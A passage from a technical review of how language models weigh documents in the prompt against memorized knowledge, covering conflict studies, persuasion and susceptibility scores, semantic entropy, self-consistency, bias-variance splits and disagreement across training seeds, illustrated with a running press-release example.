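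Augenstein adds that models reject documents more often when the conflict is artificial than when the text comes from real searches. A published rate is therefore a poor baseline for a particular case. It is more useful to compare prompts that have the same layout and wording and differ only in the evidence.

### Changing the situation but not the questions

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* tested several of these influences on the same 450 PopQA questions, split into three equal groups by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Five models answered each question without evidence, and then with a one-sentence false claim, such as the wrong director for a film. In another condition, the model's own answer stayed in the conversation, and the next message said that a new source disagreed, gave the false claim and repeated the question. Finally, for 100 of the questions,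 the prompt told the model which source to use.

The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the false claim.

| Model | Claim alone | After the model's own answer | Same, least-viewed subjects | Same, most-viewed subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
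| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |

Four of the five models followed a lone claim almost every time. Once a model had given its own answer, the rate fell for all of them, though barely for Gemini. Part of the drop may come from the announcement that the sources disagree, because the lone claim came without that announcement. Telling a model in a single message what it had said earlier had much less effect on some models. GPT-5.5, for example, still followed the claim 98.2% of the time. The closed-book and open-book questions should go into separate conversations, because otherwise the closed-book answer becomes part of the prompt and makes the model look more resistant to evidence than it is.

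The models were also less likely to abandon well-known facts, probably because those facts appeared more often in training. The difference between the least-viewed and most-viewed subjects was 21 to 31 percentage points for every model except Gemini. In the single-message condition, Llama 4 Maverick followed the false claim in 57% of cases where its closed-book answer was correct and 83% of cases where it was wrong. Stale priors probably behave more like the correct answers, since an outdated belief was once true and had plenty of support in the training text.

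DeepSeek V3 is another case where the "neither" bin matters. After giving its own answer, it followed the claim 53.4% of the time, kept its own answer about 21% of the time, and gave neither answer 25.5% of the time, often because it hedged. Judged by the follow rate alone, its prior would look like the firmest of the five.

The instruction about which source to use had the largest effect. When the prompt said to answer only from the document, all five models almost always did. When it said to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, three of them followed the document's claim at most 12% of the time. The document-only instruction is also a quick way to test whether a model can read the evidence. If a model names Haddad when told to answer only from the press release, but Lind when asked without that instruction, it can evidently read the release.

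These percentages describe sets of questions and don't show how certain a model was about any one answer. The study collected one answer per question in each condition, at temperature zero. A model that assigns a probability of 0.51 to its remembered answer then gives the same reply as one that assigns it 0.99, so the study could not measure how much a model's answers would vary across samples.

### Measuring how strong the prior is

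A closed-book answer shows a model's prior, but a diagnosis also needs the prior's strength. *ClashEval* measured this as the average probability that a model gave to the tokens of its closed-book answer. Models with more probable closed-book answers adopted the document's answer less often. A rise of 10 percentage points in closed-book probability went with a fall of 1 to 4.5 points in the rate of following the document (slopes of −0.1 to −0.45). Even at the steepest slope, raising the probability from 0 to 1 would lower that rate by only 45 points, so other factors must account for much of the variation. Token probability is still a useful indicator, though it is not available for some commercial models.

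*ClashEval* also varied how far the document departed from the truth. It multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved dates by up to 100 years, and altered names to three different degrees, changing Bob Green to Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface. The models followed the document less as the changes grew.

This result is a problem for the simple Gaussian model, in which the gain stays the same however far the page is from the prior. The test that raises the printed revenue to $80 million also assumes the gain is constant. If that figure looks implausible, the gain may fall, so smaller changes are safer.

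Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, compare the whole distribution of answers with and without a document. Their *persuasion score* for a document c and a question q is

ψ(c, q) = Σ p(a | c, q) log [p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)],

with the sum running over all answers a. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is zero if the document changes nothing. The *susceptibility score* of a question is the average persuasion score over many documents,

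χ(q) = Σ p(c) ψ(c, q),

which equals the average reduction in the entropy of the answers when a document is added. Formally, p(a | q) is itself an average over possible documents, but the closed-book distribution can stand in for it in an example.

Suppose a model's closed-book probabilities are 0.8 for "Lind" and 0.1 each for "Haddad" and "Hadley". With the press release, they become 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The persuasion score is 0.7 log 7 + 0.2 log 0.25 + 0.1 log 1, or about 1.08 with natural logarithms. If the model misread the name and gave the 0.7 to "Hadley" instead, the score would be the same, because it measures the size of the shift but not its direction. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) includes direction, as the gain does, by using a *targeted persuasion score* that measures how far a document moves the answers towards a chosen target. This score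 uses the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability has to move and how far.

A low susceptibility score does not prove that the prior is strong, either, because a model that cannot read any of the documents scores zero on every question. Du and colleagues reduced this problem by using the same simple sentence patterns for real subjects and for invented ones, about which a model can have learned little. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, susceptibility was significantly lower for real subjects than for invented ones in 73 of 122 kinds of open-ended question and 61 of 122 kinds of yes-or-no question. Susceptibility also tended to be lower for facts that appeared more often in the training text, with a modest correlation of −0.23. To save computation, the team looked only at next-token probabilities, which can mislead when the two competing answers begin with the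 same token.

Another candidate is the spread of the closed-book answers. In the Gaussian model, evidence shifts a wide prior more than a narrow one, so a document should change a model's answers more if they were inconsistent without it. Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, tested this on three models of about seven billion parameters each, with questions about facts that never change, facts that change over time and facts that people dispute. They sampled ten answers to each question and calculated the semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning. They then measured how far a document shifted the answers, using a version of the persuasion score with the same kind of grouping.

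For Llama-2 on facts that change over time, closed-book semantic entropy had almost no correlation with the shift (r = 0.003). The number of edits to a fact on Wikidata, a public database, was a better predictor, with a correlation of −0.27. Facts with many edits were harder to update from a document, which is a problem for questions such as who runs a company.

The correlation may be missing because high closed-book entropy has several causes. A model may be guessing because it has learned no answer, or it may have learned two competing answers, and a document may affect these cases differently. Another reason may be that the measure of persuasion, like the original score, ignores direction. *ClashEval* instead counted how often models adopted the document's answer, and found that closed-book confidence helped predict this. Closed-book spread should not be the only measure of prior strength,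 but these results do not show that confidence is irrelevant.

The value of edit counts is also uncertain, because *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* found that they predicted nothing once it accounted for popularity. Its questions were mostly about facts that stay the same, such as who wrote a book, and it counted edits to the subject's whole entry rather than edits to the particular fact. The earlier result is probably a better guide for facts that change.

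The three bins also help interpret DYNAMICQA. Marjanović and colleagues call a case *stubborn* if the model repeats a closed-book answer that differs from the document's. On facts that change over time, 7 to 9% of cases were stubborn, depending on the model. But the models failed to give the document's answer in 34 to 50% of cases, so answers in the "neither" bin must have outnumbered stubborn ones by more than two to one, unless many of them were the closed-book answer reworded. For these small models, a strong prior seems to explain only a minority of the failures.

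### Removing the prior with invented names

The most direct way to test whether a prior is responsible is to remove it. For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions for each. They then replaced the people, places, dates and numbers with fictitious ones. Rules kept each text coherent. For instance, the injured and the dead still added up to the number of casualties, and events stayed in order. A model cannot have memorised the answers to questions about an invented space programme, so it has to take them from the text.

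All nine models did worse on the invented versions. Accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points on questions that required reasoning and whose answers had changed. But only 1.0 to 3.2% of the wrong answers to these questions matched the answer for the original article. Familiar names evidently help models work with a text even when the models are not repeating a memorized answer.

Stale priors could still be common despite the low figure, because with every name changed, little in the text could prompt the old answer. A press release about a real company still contains the company's name, which triggers "Lind". Tighidet and colleagues also replaced only some of the names and numbers, leaving familiar and altered facts side by side. Accuracy fell until about half of them had been replaced, then partly recovered as the rest were replaced too. They attribute the dip to conflict between the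 facts the models had memorized and those in the text.

In the running example, the control replaces the names of the company, Lind and Haddad with invented ones throughout the press release and changes nothing else. If the model now names the new chief executive correctly, the original failure depended on what it had learned about the real company, which points to a stale prior. If it still fails, it is having trouble reading the page or working out who succeeded whom. The altered press release needs to be scanned as poorly as the original, because a clean copy would remove the noisy perception along with the prior.

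Even then, the control is slightly biased towards finding reading problems. In MemoReason, accuracy fell by 1.9 to 9.3 points on questions that only required the model to find a changed answer stated in the text. Some models therefore find unfamiliar names harder to pick out, so a model that would read the real names correctly can be expected to make an occasional error on the invented version.

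## Measuring spread across repeated answers from one model

Comparing one answer given without the evidence (closed-book) with one given with it (open-book) shows whether the evidence changed the model's reply. Sampling many answers under each condition also shows how likely the model is to give each reply. Only the generated tokens vary between samples, so repeated sampling measures how the model divides its probability among the possible answers to a fixed prompt.

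### Collecting and grouping the answers

Suppose someone asks a model who runs the company, 20 times without the press release and 20 times with it, using the same settings and a new conversation each time. The model might answer as follows.

| | Closed-book | Open-book |
|---|---|---|
| "Lind" | 18 | 12 |
| "Haddad" | 0 | 6 |
| "Hadley" | 0 | 2 |
| "Moreau" | 2 | 0 |
| Majority share | 0.90 | 0.60 |
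| Entropy | 0.33 | 0.90 |

If n(k) of the n answers fall into group k, then

majority share = max n(k)/n, and Ĥ = −Σ [n(k)/n] log [n(k)/n],

with the sum running over the groups. When each group contains answers with the same meaning, Ĥ is an estimate of the *semantic entropy*. Software that reports token probabilities allows a variant, which adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group instead of counting them.

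The rise in entropy when the model got the press release doesn't show that the release confused it. Entropy also rises when a model is partway through switching from one firm answer to another, because its samples are split between the two. If the release had worked well and produced 18 answers of "Haddad" and two of "Lind", the entropy would have been 0.33 again. Entropy doesn't depend on which answer is most common, so we still need the memory, evidence and "neither" bins.

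Grouping takes some care when answers are sentences. Following earlier work on semantic entropy, *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) groups two answers together if a language model trained for the task judges that each implies the other. This rule can separate answers that agree but differ in detail. "Haddad, who took over last spring" implies "Haddad", but the reverse doesn't hold, so a strict judge would put them in different groups. Letting the answering model reason freely and comparing only the final name is safer.

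Refusals and other unusable replies can also look like disagreement. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found 20 distinct answers from one model on a multiple-choice test with four options. After he removed the replies that matched no option, four distinct answers remained.

### Temperature and truncation

Changing the temperature changes the spread of answers even when the model and its input stay the same. If a single token decides the answer, sampling at temperature T raises each token's original probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If "Haddad" has probability 0.7 and "Lind" 0.3 at temperature 1, the probabilities become 0.84 and 0.16 at temperature 0.5, and 0.60 and 0.40 at temperature 2. The entropy rises from 0.43 nats at temperature 0.5 to 0.61 at temperature 1 and 0.67 at temperature 2. If the model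 reasons before it answers, temperature affects every token of the reasoning, and no simple formula predicts the effect on the final answers.

Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before sampling. A common rule, *top-p*, keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a set threshold, such as 90%. If "Lind" has a probability of 92%, top-p at that setting discards everything else, so the model answers "Lind" every time even though it gave 8% to other names.

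Raising the temperature to bring out hidden alternatives can make the answers harder to interpret. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, counted the tokens that each cut-off rule allows. For top-p, the median rose from two at temperature 1 to about 90,000 at temperature 2, because most software applies the temperature before truncating. With that many tokens allowed, some answers would be garbled, and someone sorting them could easily mistake the garbled text for misreadings of the page.

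Sampling at temperature 1 without truncation is a natural choice for diagnosis, because the share of samples giving each answer then estimates the model's own probability for that answer. Published studies use different settings (Tan and colleagues sampled at 0.5, Althoubi at 0.6), so an entropy from one study can't serve as a benchmark for another.

### Why small samples understate entropy

Ĥ is a *plug-in* estimate, which means that it puts observed shares where the formula calls for true probabilities. On average it comes out too low. With K possible groups and n samples, the shortfall is about

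(K − 1)/(2n).

If a model is equally likely to answer "Lind" or "Haddad", its true entropy is 0.69. Ten samples usually won't split five to five, and every uneven split has a lower entropy. Averaged over all possible sets of ten, the estimate is 0.64, which is 1/20, or 0.05, too low, as the formula predicts. With 50 samples the shortfall is only 0.01.

Adding (K − 1)/(2n) back requires knowing K, which includes groups that have not turned up yet. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports that the standard count-based estimate is lower than the true semantic entropy, and proposes a better one that first estimates the number of groups. That estimated number also predicted wrong answers well by itself, beating many measures that were more complicated.

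The shortfall matters when comparing closed-book with open-book answers, even if both have the same number of samples. A model might guess among six names without the press release and choose between two with it. With ten samples, the shortfalls are about 0.25 and 0.05, so the estimates would understate the drop in entropy by about 0.2.

Identical answers can also give a false impression of certainty. If the model's true probability of answering "Haddad" is 5%, ten samples will all miss it about 60% of the time, and the estimated entropy will then be zero. If all ten answers are "Lind", the 95% upper limit on the combined probability of all other answers is still about 26%. Thirty identical answers lower that limit to about 10%. Taking more than ten samples is therefore useful when a model seems to ignore the evidence completely, since a small share of "Haddad" answers would show that the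 release had some effect.

### Agreement as a sign of a correct answer

Researchers first used repeated sampling to make answers more accurate. In *self-consistency*, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, a model works through a problem several times and the software returns the most common final answer. The method assumes that correct lines of reasoning agree on an answer more often than mistaken ones do. In the same year, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced *semantic entropy*, now a widely used error detector that flags a question when the sampled answers differ in meaning.

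If all 20 open-book answers agree on a wrong answer, the error doesn't necessarily come from the model's prior. That inference requires agreement to be a reliable sign that the model has processed its input properly, and studies of wrong answers give several reasons to doubt this.

Tan and colleagues measured how often nine models, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, repeat the same mistake on trivia and science questions. When a model's answer at temperature zero was wrong, they drew 15 more samples. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the first answer. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed roughly level or rose slightly, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

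Tan and colleagues then tested whether semantic entropy could detect the errors of four models. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. This gap follows almost directly from the definition, because an answer that the model repeats 15 times has little or no entropy to detect. The important finding is how common self-consistent errors are. Tan and colleagues don't establish what causes them, but suggest widespread misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training.

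*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, makes agreement across samples a weaker sign of correctness. The study compared five models before and after post-training on 22,267 questions, without giving them any documents. It counted an error as high-confidence if the model gave the answer's tokens an average probability of at least 0.95. Each model made 38 to 104 such errors before post-training and 560 to 2,061 after it. When the team drew ten more answers to each of these questions from the post-trained models, 68.4% of the errors were stable, meaning that repeated samples gave the same false answer. The AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.78 for the original models and 0.51 for the post-trained ones, so agreement had become almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

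High-confidence errors were most common on fairly obscure subjects, whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month. Consistent answers may therefore not reflect a strong prior. A model that always answers "Lind" may have seen that name in thousands of articles, or it may have only a weak association that post-training has sharpened. Comparing how much its answers vary on this question and on questions it answers correctly helps distinguish the two. If the model rarely varies its answers to any question, 20 identical answers about the chief executive are weak evidence of a firm belief.

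### Why samples agree on a wrong answer

A model's samples may agree on a wrong answer simply because it prefers that answer to the others. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, measured how much of this agreement a fixed preference can explain. They selected runs of 32 or 50 samples on a single question in which the most common answer was wrong. For each run, they used the model's other runs on the same question to estimate how often it gave each answer. They then simulated independent draws with those probabilities and compared the simulated agreement with the real agreement.

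For five models with downloadable weights, the simulation reproduced 100 to 106% of the agreement on GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice science questions) and AIME (competition mathematics with open-ended answers). The excess over 100% came from estimating preferences from few runs. For three sizes of GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81 to 93% of the agreement on GPQA-Diamond and 59 to 78% on AIME.

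Zhang and colleagues can't tell whether this difference came from the models or from how the answers were collected. The GPT-4.1 data came from 53 people in a graduate course, who each used their own prompts, while the other five models answered under one fixed procedure. The varied prompts could plausibly explain the difference. When the team let preferences vary from run to run, the simulation more than made up the shortfall on AIME.

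With the prompt, weights and settings held constant, the software draws every answer independently from the same distribution, so agreement among the answers reflects only the shape of that distribution. Taking 200 samples instead of 20 would measure the preference for "Lind" more precisely, but would not show whether it comes from old articles or from a garbled encoding.

Written reasoning could reduce this agreement, because each sample can reach its answer in a different way. Althoubi tested this with Qwen3, a model family whose reasoning mode can be turned on or off without changing the weights. He drew eight samples per problem on five mathematics, science and general-knowledge benchmarks. The study covers 74,944 samples from eight model configurations. Half of the samples come from the direct comparison of Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, which used the versions with 8 and 32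 billion parameters.

To measure how far the wrong answers agree, he used a *collision index*, the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random from the samples for one problem are the same:

C = Σ n(a)[n(a) − 1] / (n[n − 1]),

where n is the number of wrong answers, n(a) is the number that give the particular wrong answer a, and the sum runs over all the wrong answers. If eight samples contain two of "Haddad", five of "Lind" and one of "Hadley", then six are wrong and C is (5 × 4 + 1 × 0)/(6 × 5), or 0.67.

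The index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks), by 0.035 to 0.431 with a median of 0.133. On MATH-500, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model, and the number of distinct answers fell from 522 to 339. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the two modes got different problems wrong. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on problems where each mode had produced at least two errors, and the index still rose in all nine comparisons with enough data. Four of the original ten differences were too uncertain on their own to rule out zero, so the evidence comes mostly from the consistency across comparisons. Another limitation is that both models belong to one family.

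Reasoning also made models wrong less often, which partly hid the fact that their wrong answers were more alike. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14% on average. As a result, voting over eight samples on MATH-500 helped about equally with and without reasoning, closing a quarter of the gap between single-sample accuracy and a perfect score.

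### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, seem to have found the opposite. They wanted to know whether capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically, and they split models' errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

For numerical answers, bias is the distance from the average answer to the correct one, and variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their average. If a model's answers about revenue average $41 million with a standard deviation of $1 million, and the correct figure is $50 million, then bias² is 81, the variance is 1, and variance makes up about 1% of the error. Hägele and colleagues call this share *error-incoherence*. They compute it for a set of questions by dividing the total variance by the total error.

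Multiple-choice answers need another version. Each sample i gives a probability to every option, f(i). The average f̄ comes from averaging the logarithms of these probabilities and rescaling so that the results sum to one. The split is then

average of −log f(i)[correct] = −log f̄[correct] + average of KL(f̄ ‖ f(i)),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the persuasion score. The first term on the right plays the part of bias² and the second that of variance. Suppose one sample gives "Haddad" 0.9 and "Lind" 0.1, and another gives the reverse. Their average is 0.5 for each name. The bias term is 0.69 and the variance term 0.51, so variance accounts for 42% of the error. If both samples gave "Lind" 0.9, the bias term would be 2.30 and the variance term zero.

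The team usually took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models. The variance share was larger for questions that the models reasoned about for longer. Among samples for the same question, it was also larger in the half with longer reasoning, although the two halves were about equally accurate. On GPQA and MMLU, another multiple-choice benchmark, each sample's prompt contained a different random set of worked examples, so some of the variance on these benchmarks comes from changes in the input, which plain repeated sampling would hold fixed.

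Althoubi found that reasoning makes errors more alike, while Hägele and colleagues found that errors vary more when reasoning is longer. Both results can be true because the collision index uses only wrong answers, whereas the variance share also rises when a model switches between right and wrong answers. The table gives both measures for some sets of eight answers to a question whose correct answer is "Haddad". The variance share comes from a squared-error version of the bias-variance split, which Hägele and colleagues also report.

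| Eight answers | Entropy | Collision index | Variance share of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All "Lind" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All "Hadley" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Four "Haddad", four "Lind" | 0.69 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Eight different wrong names | 2.08 | 0 | 0.44 |

If a model moved from the last row to the row above it, its errors would be more concentrated by Althoubi's measure and slightly more incoherent by the other measure.

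The studies also varied reasoning in different ways. Althoubi switched it on for a fixed set of problems, while Hägele and colleagues mostly compared reasoning that was naturally longer or shorter. A model may reason for longer because it has run into difficulty, so longer reasoning could be a result of uncertainty as well as a cause. When Hägele's team gave the models larger reasoning budgets, the variance share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. That drop fits better with Althoubi's result. Althoubi himself cites work by Ghosal and colleagues in which forcing a model to reason past its natural stopping point made its answers more varied.

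If the model's answers about the press release vary after long reasoning, it may have misread the page, or it may have read "Haddad succeeds Lind" correctly and then reasoned its way to accepting the sentence in some samples and rejecting it in others. The written reasoning may help distinguish these cases, for instance if some samples quote the sentence correctly and others give the wrong name.

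### Repeated misreadings of a document

Most experiments on wrong agreement gave the model no document to misread. Exceptions include Byerly and Khashabi's (2024) study of long prompts, *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems*, and a retrieval test by Roush and colleagues.

| Study | Benchmarks | Evidence in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | SciQ, TriviaQA | None |
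| Huang and colleagues | PopQA, TriviaQA | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPQA-Diamond, AIME | None |
| Althoubi | MATH-500, AIME, AMC, GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro | None |
| Hägele and colleagues | GPQA, MMLU, questions about AI safety | None |
| Hägele and colleagues | SWE-bench | A software bug report, with code the model can inspect |
| Byerly and Khashabi | NQ-Open and seven long-document benchmarks | Documents containing the answer |
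| Roush and colleagues | Needle retrieval | A novel with the answer hidden in it |

In the studies marked "None" in the table, the model has no separate source to weigh against its memory, though the question itself may contain information, as a mathematics problem does. These studies show that models repeat wrong answers, but they can't show how often the cause is a stale prior and how often it is a misreading.

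Byerly and Khashabi isolated a fault in how models use the prompt. They gave models 10, 20 or 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question, and placed that document at the beginning, middle or end. In one task, the model had to identify the document that held the answer, and they drew eight samples at temperature 1. With 30 documents and the right one at the end, all eight samples missed it in nearly 60% of cases.

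A stale prior probably doesn't explain these failures, because the correct reply depended on the document's position in that particular prompt, which a model would not know from its training. The models favoured some positions over others, and this preference was present in every sample. In one example, seven of eight samples chose the first document when the answer was in the last. A count of cases in which all eight samples failed doesn't show that all eight agreed, but Byerly and Khashabi report that a majority often chose the same kind of early document.

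When the task asked for the answer itself, going from eight samples to 16 improved accuracy by less than one percentage point. When the task was to find the document, more samples made the combined answer worse. Varying the temperature from 0.2 to 1.8 changed overall accuracy but did not remove the effect of position. Across seven other long-document benchmarks and eight models, combining samples significantly improved results in only three of 56 cases.

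Poor reading can also make a model's answers vary more. Roush and colleagues hid 16 key-value pairs in novels and asked models for the value matching each key. The entropy of the answer's first token rose from 0.02 in texts of 8,000 tokens to 0.37 in texts of one million. The models became less certain as the text grew, so repeated samples would vary more. One possible reason this differs from Byerly and Khashabi's result is that their 30 documents contained tempting wrong answers, whereas a model that has only partly found a string of digits has many alternatives that are about equally likely.

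Noisy perception can therefore produce either varied answers or the same wrong answer every time. Bias, as Hägele and colleagues define it, includes both the second case and the effect of a stale prior. Suppose the press release gives the revenue as $50 million. A model with a completely firm prior of $40 million gives that answer every time, and a model that misreads the 5 as a 6 answers $60 million every time. In both cases bias² is 100 and the variance is zero. Comparing these answers with each model's closed-book answer distinguishes the two cases, because only the first model gives the same answer without the release.

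This check fails when the misreading also produces "Lind", which happens if the model confuses who succeeded whom. The closed-book spread can still help, but only if the model gave several different names without the release and only "Lind" with it. In that case the release pushed the model towards "Lind", which suggests that the model misread the sentence. If the model answered "Lind" every time without the release, more samples from the same two prompts can't show whether it misread the release, and the next test has to change the page or the model.

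## Comparing training seeds and differently trained models

Repeated samples all come from one set of weights, so they can't show how much an answer depends on those weights, but asking other models the same question can. What their agreement means depends on what the models have in common, so the first step is to choose them carefully.

### Choosing the models

Suppose a developer trains a model ten times from different seeds, gives each resulting model the press release, and gets "Lind" from all ten. The models learned from the same articles, so they may all have the same old belief. But they also share an architecture, shrink images to the same resolution and receive the same scan, and any of these could produce ten identical mistakes. The agreement therefore rules out little besides an accident of one training run.

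Disagreement between seeds is more informative. If six runs answer "Haddad" and four answer "Lind", chance events in training determined the answer, so the page and the old belief must have a fairly similar influence on it. If the closed-book answers also vary from seed to seed, the articles probably created only a weak association between Lind and the company.

Exposing a stale prior requires at least one model trained on data from after the handover. If an older model answers "Lind" closed-book and a newer one answers "Haddad", the old belief probably comes from the older model's data. Published cutoff dates are only a rough guide to which answer a model will give. A corpus that ends a month after the handover contains few articles about Haddad, and Hossain and colleagues found models that had stored both office-holders and still preferred the old one. It is safer to sort models by their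 closed-book answers than by their cutoffs.

However, a newer model that answers "Haddad" with the release in its prompt may be answering from memory, so its success doesn't prove that the scan is legible.

The cleanest comparison would use two models that differ only in when their training data ends. Public models rarely allow this, since a new generation usually changes the data, the training procedure and often the architecture together. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, say the models being compared should cover a range of plausible answers, not be near-copies of one another, and be about equally good, because weaker models add disagreement unrelated to the question. They recommend models of similar size from different developers. For finding stale priors, the models should also have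 a range of cutoff dates.

### Splitting the entropy

Once several models have answered, their answers can be pooled and the entropy of the pool split into two parts. With M models, where pᵢ is model i's distribution of answers and p̄ is the average of these distributions,

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pᵢ) + (1/M) Σ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄).

The first term on the right is the mean member entropy, which measures how unsure the models are individually. The second is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of each model from the pool, which measures how much the models disagree.

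| Ten models | Pooled entropy | Mean member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each names Haddad in 10% of its answers, otherwise Lind | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| One always names Haddad, nine always name Lind | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Each names Haddad in half of its answers, otherwise Lind | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Five always name Haddad, five always name Lind | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| All always name Lind | 0 | 0 | 0 |

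Small samples distort the split because entropy is underestimated more when there are fewer answers, and each model has fewer answers than the pool. With ten models, ten answers each and two possible names, the mean member entropy is underestimated by about 0.05 and the pooled entropy by only about 0.005. Subtracting the mean member entropy from the pooled entropy then gives a disagreement of about 0.045 even if all ten models are identical. Anyone reporting a small disagreement should first check that it exceeds this figure, for instance by splitting one model's samples into ten groups and treating the groups as separate models.

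Mean member entropy includes ignorance that all the models share, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues warn against reading it as the question's inherent uncertainty and reading the disagreement term as the models' lack of knowledge. For example, ten models that have never heard of the company may all guess among the same names with the same probabilities, in which case their disagreement is zero.

### How much error seeds can reveal

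Ravanbakhsh and colleagues set out to measure how much of a model's error shows up as disagreement. Their measure starts from the loss, the average of −log p(correct next token) over a body of text. They combine the models into a pool by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities and rescaling, and define the spread as the average loss of the members minus the loss of the pool. Some loss, E, would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is not fully predictable. The rest splits into two parts:

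average member loss − E = spread + (pool loss − E).

They call the spread the visible part of the error, because disagreement reveals it, and the rest the invisible part, which includes every mistake that all the members share.

With this kind of pool, the spread equals the average of KL(pool ‖ member). This is the variance term in the split that Hägele and colleagues applied to repeated samples, except that it averages over models instead of samples. Two models that give "Haddad" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have a spread of 0.51 but a disagreement of 0.37 in the entropy split. Figures from the two measures therefore aren't interchangeable, although Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the measures follow similar trends.

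They measured the spread on web pages from August 2026, which few of the models can have seen in training, and found that it shrinks slowly as models grow, in proportion to N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ is between 0.08 and 0.20. The table covers the public model families with several seeds at each size. The third column is calculated from γ, and the last gives the visible share of the error at the smallest and largest size.

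| Family | Range of sizes | Fall in spread for ten times the parameters | Visible share of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million to 405 million | 27% | 8% to 12% |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 7 million to 1.3 billion | 31% | 5% to 12% |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 191 million to 1.3 billion | 30% | 9% to 12% |
| Delphi | 447 million to 9.7 billion | 37% | 9% to 14% |

The visible share rises with size because the invisible part shrinks faster than the spread, but in these families disagreement between seeds still accounts for only about a tenth of the error that a better model could avoid. The shares depend on E, which nobody knows exactly, and the table uses a value at the high end of the plausible range, which makes the shares larger. They also describe next-word prediction on ordinary web pages, and could be quite different for questions about chief executives. But if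 every run learned the same belief from the same articles, that belief belongs to the invisible part by definition, however large that part is.

The spread also depends on the kind of text: it was higher on chess games, folk tunes in letter notation, chemical formulas written as strings and computer-checked proofs than on web text. Seeds that disagree about an unusual document may therefore disagree about every document of that type, so the fair baseline is their disagreement on similar documents that cause no conflict.

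One bad training run can also distort the result. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues dropped Pythia runs with a loss well above the median for their size, and this changed the estimate of γ from 0.17 to 0.14. It makes sense to check that all runs do about equally well on easy questions before counting their answers in a diagnosis.

#### Adding context

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how disagreement between models changed as the models saw more of a book before predicting the next words, which is related to whether a document in the prompt makes models agree more. They used 128 passages from 77 books and up to 2,048 tokens of preceding text, or 32,768 for three pairs that each combined a Qwen2.5 and a Qwen3 model. Disagreement fell sharply over roughly the first 16 tokens and then hardly changed, though it rose slightly in the models trained on C4.

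These were ordinary passages that weren't chosen to contradict what the models had learned, so the flat curve doesn't predict how a press release about a new chief executive will affect disagreement. But it suggests that length alone has little effect once the prompt contains a sentence or two. If adding the release changes the disagreement substantially, its content is more likely to be the cause than its length.

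#### Cheap substitutes for new seeds

Training a large model ten times costs too much for most purposes, so developers often branch instead: they train one model part of the way, copy it, and continue each copy with the remaining data in a different order. To see what this does to disagreement, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained their own small models, which predict text one character at a time. If the copies share a fraction f of their training, the share of the spread that they lose, compared with fully separate runs, is about

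0.857 × f^0.445.

Copies that share a tenth of their training lose about 31% of the spread, and copies that branch halfway lose about 63%. Extrapolating the formula to copies that share 90% of their training gives a loss of 82%. LoRA, which freezes the model and trains only a small set of added weights, reduced the spread by a further factor of two to four compared with ordinary copies from the same point.

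Many public "variants" of a model start from one pretrained model and differ only in their later tuning. Their agreement about Lind would be little more informative than getting the same answer from one model twice.

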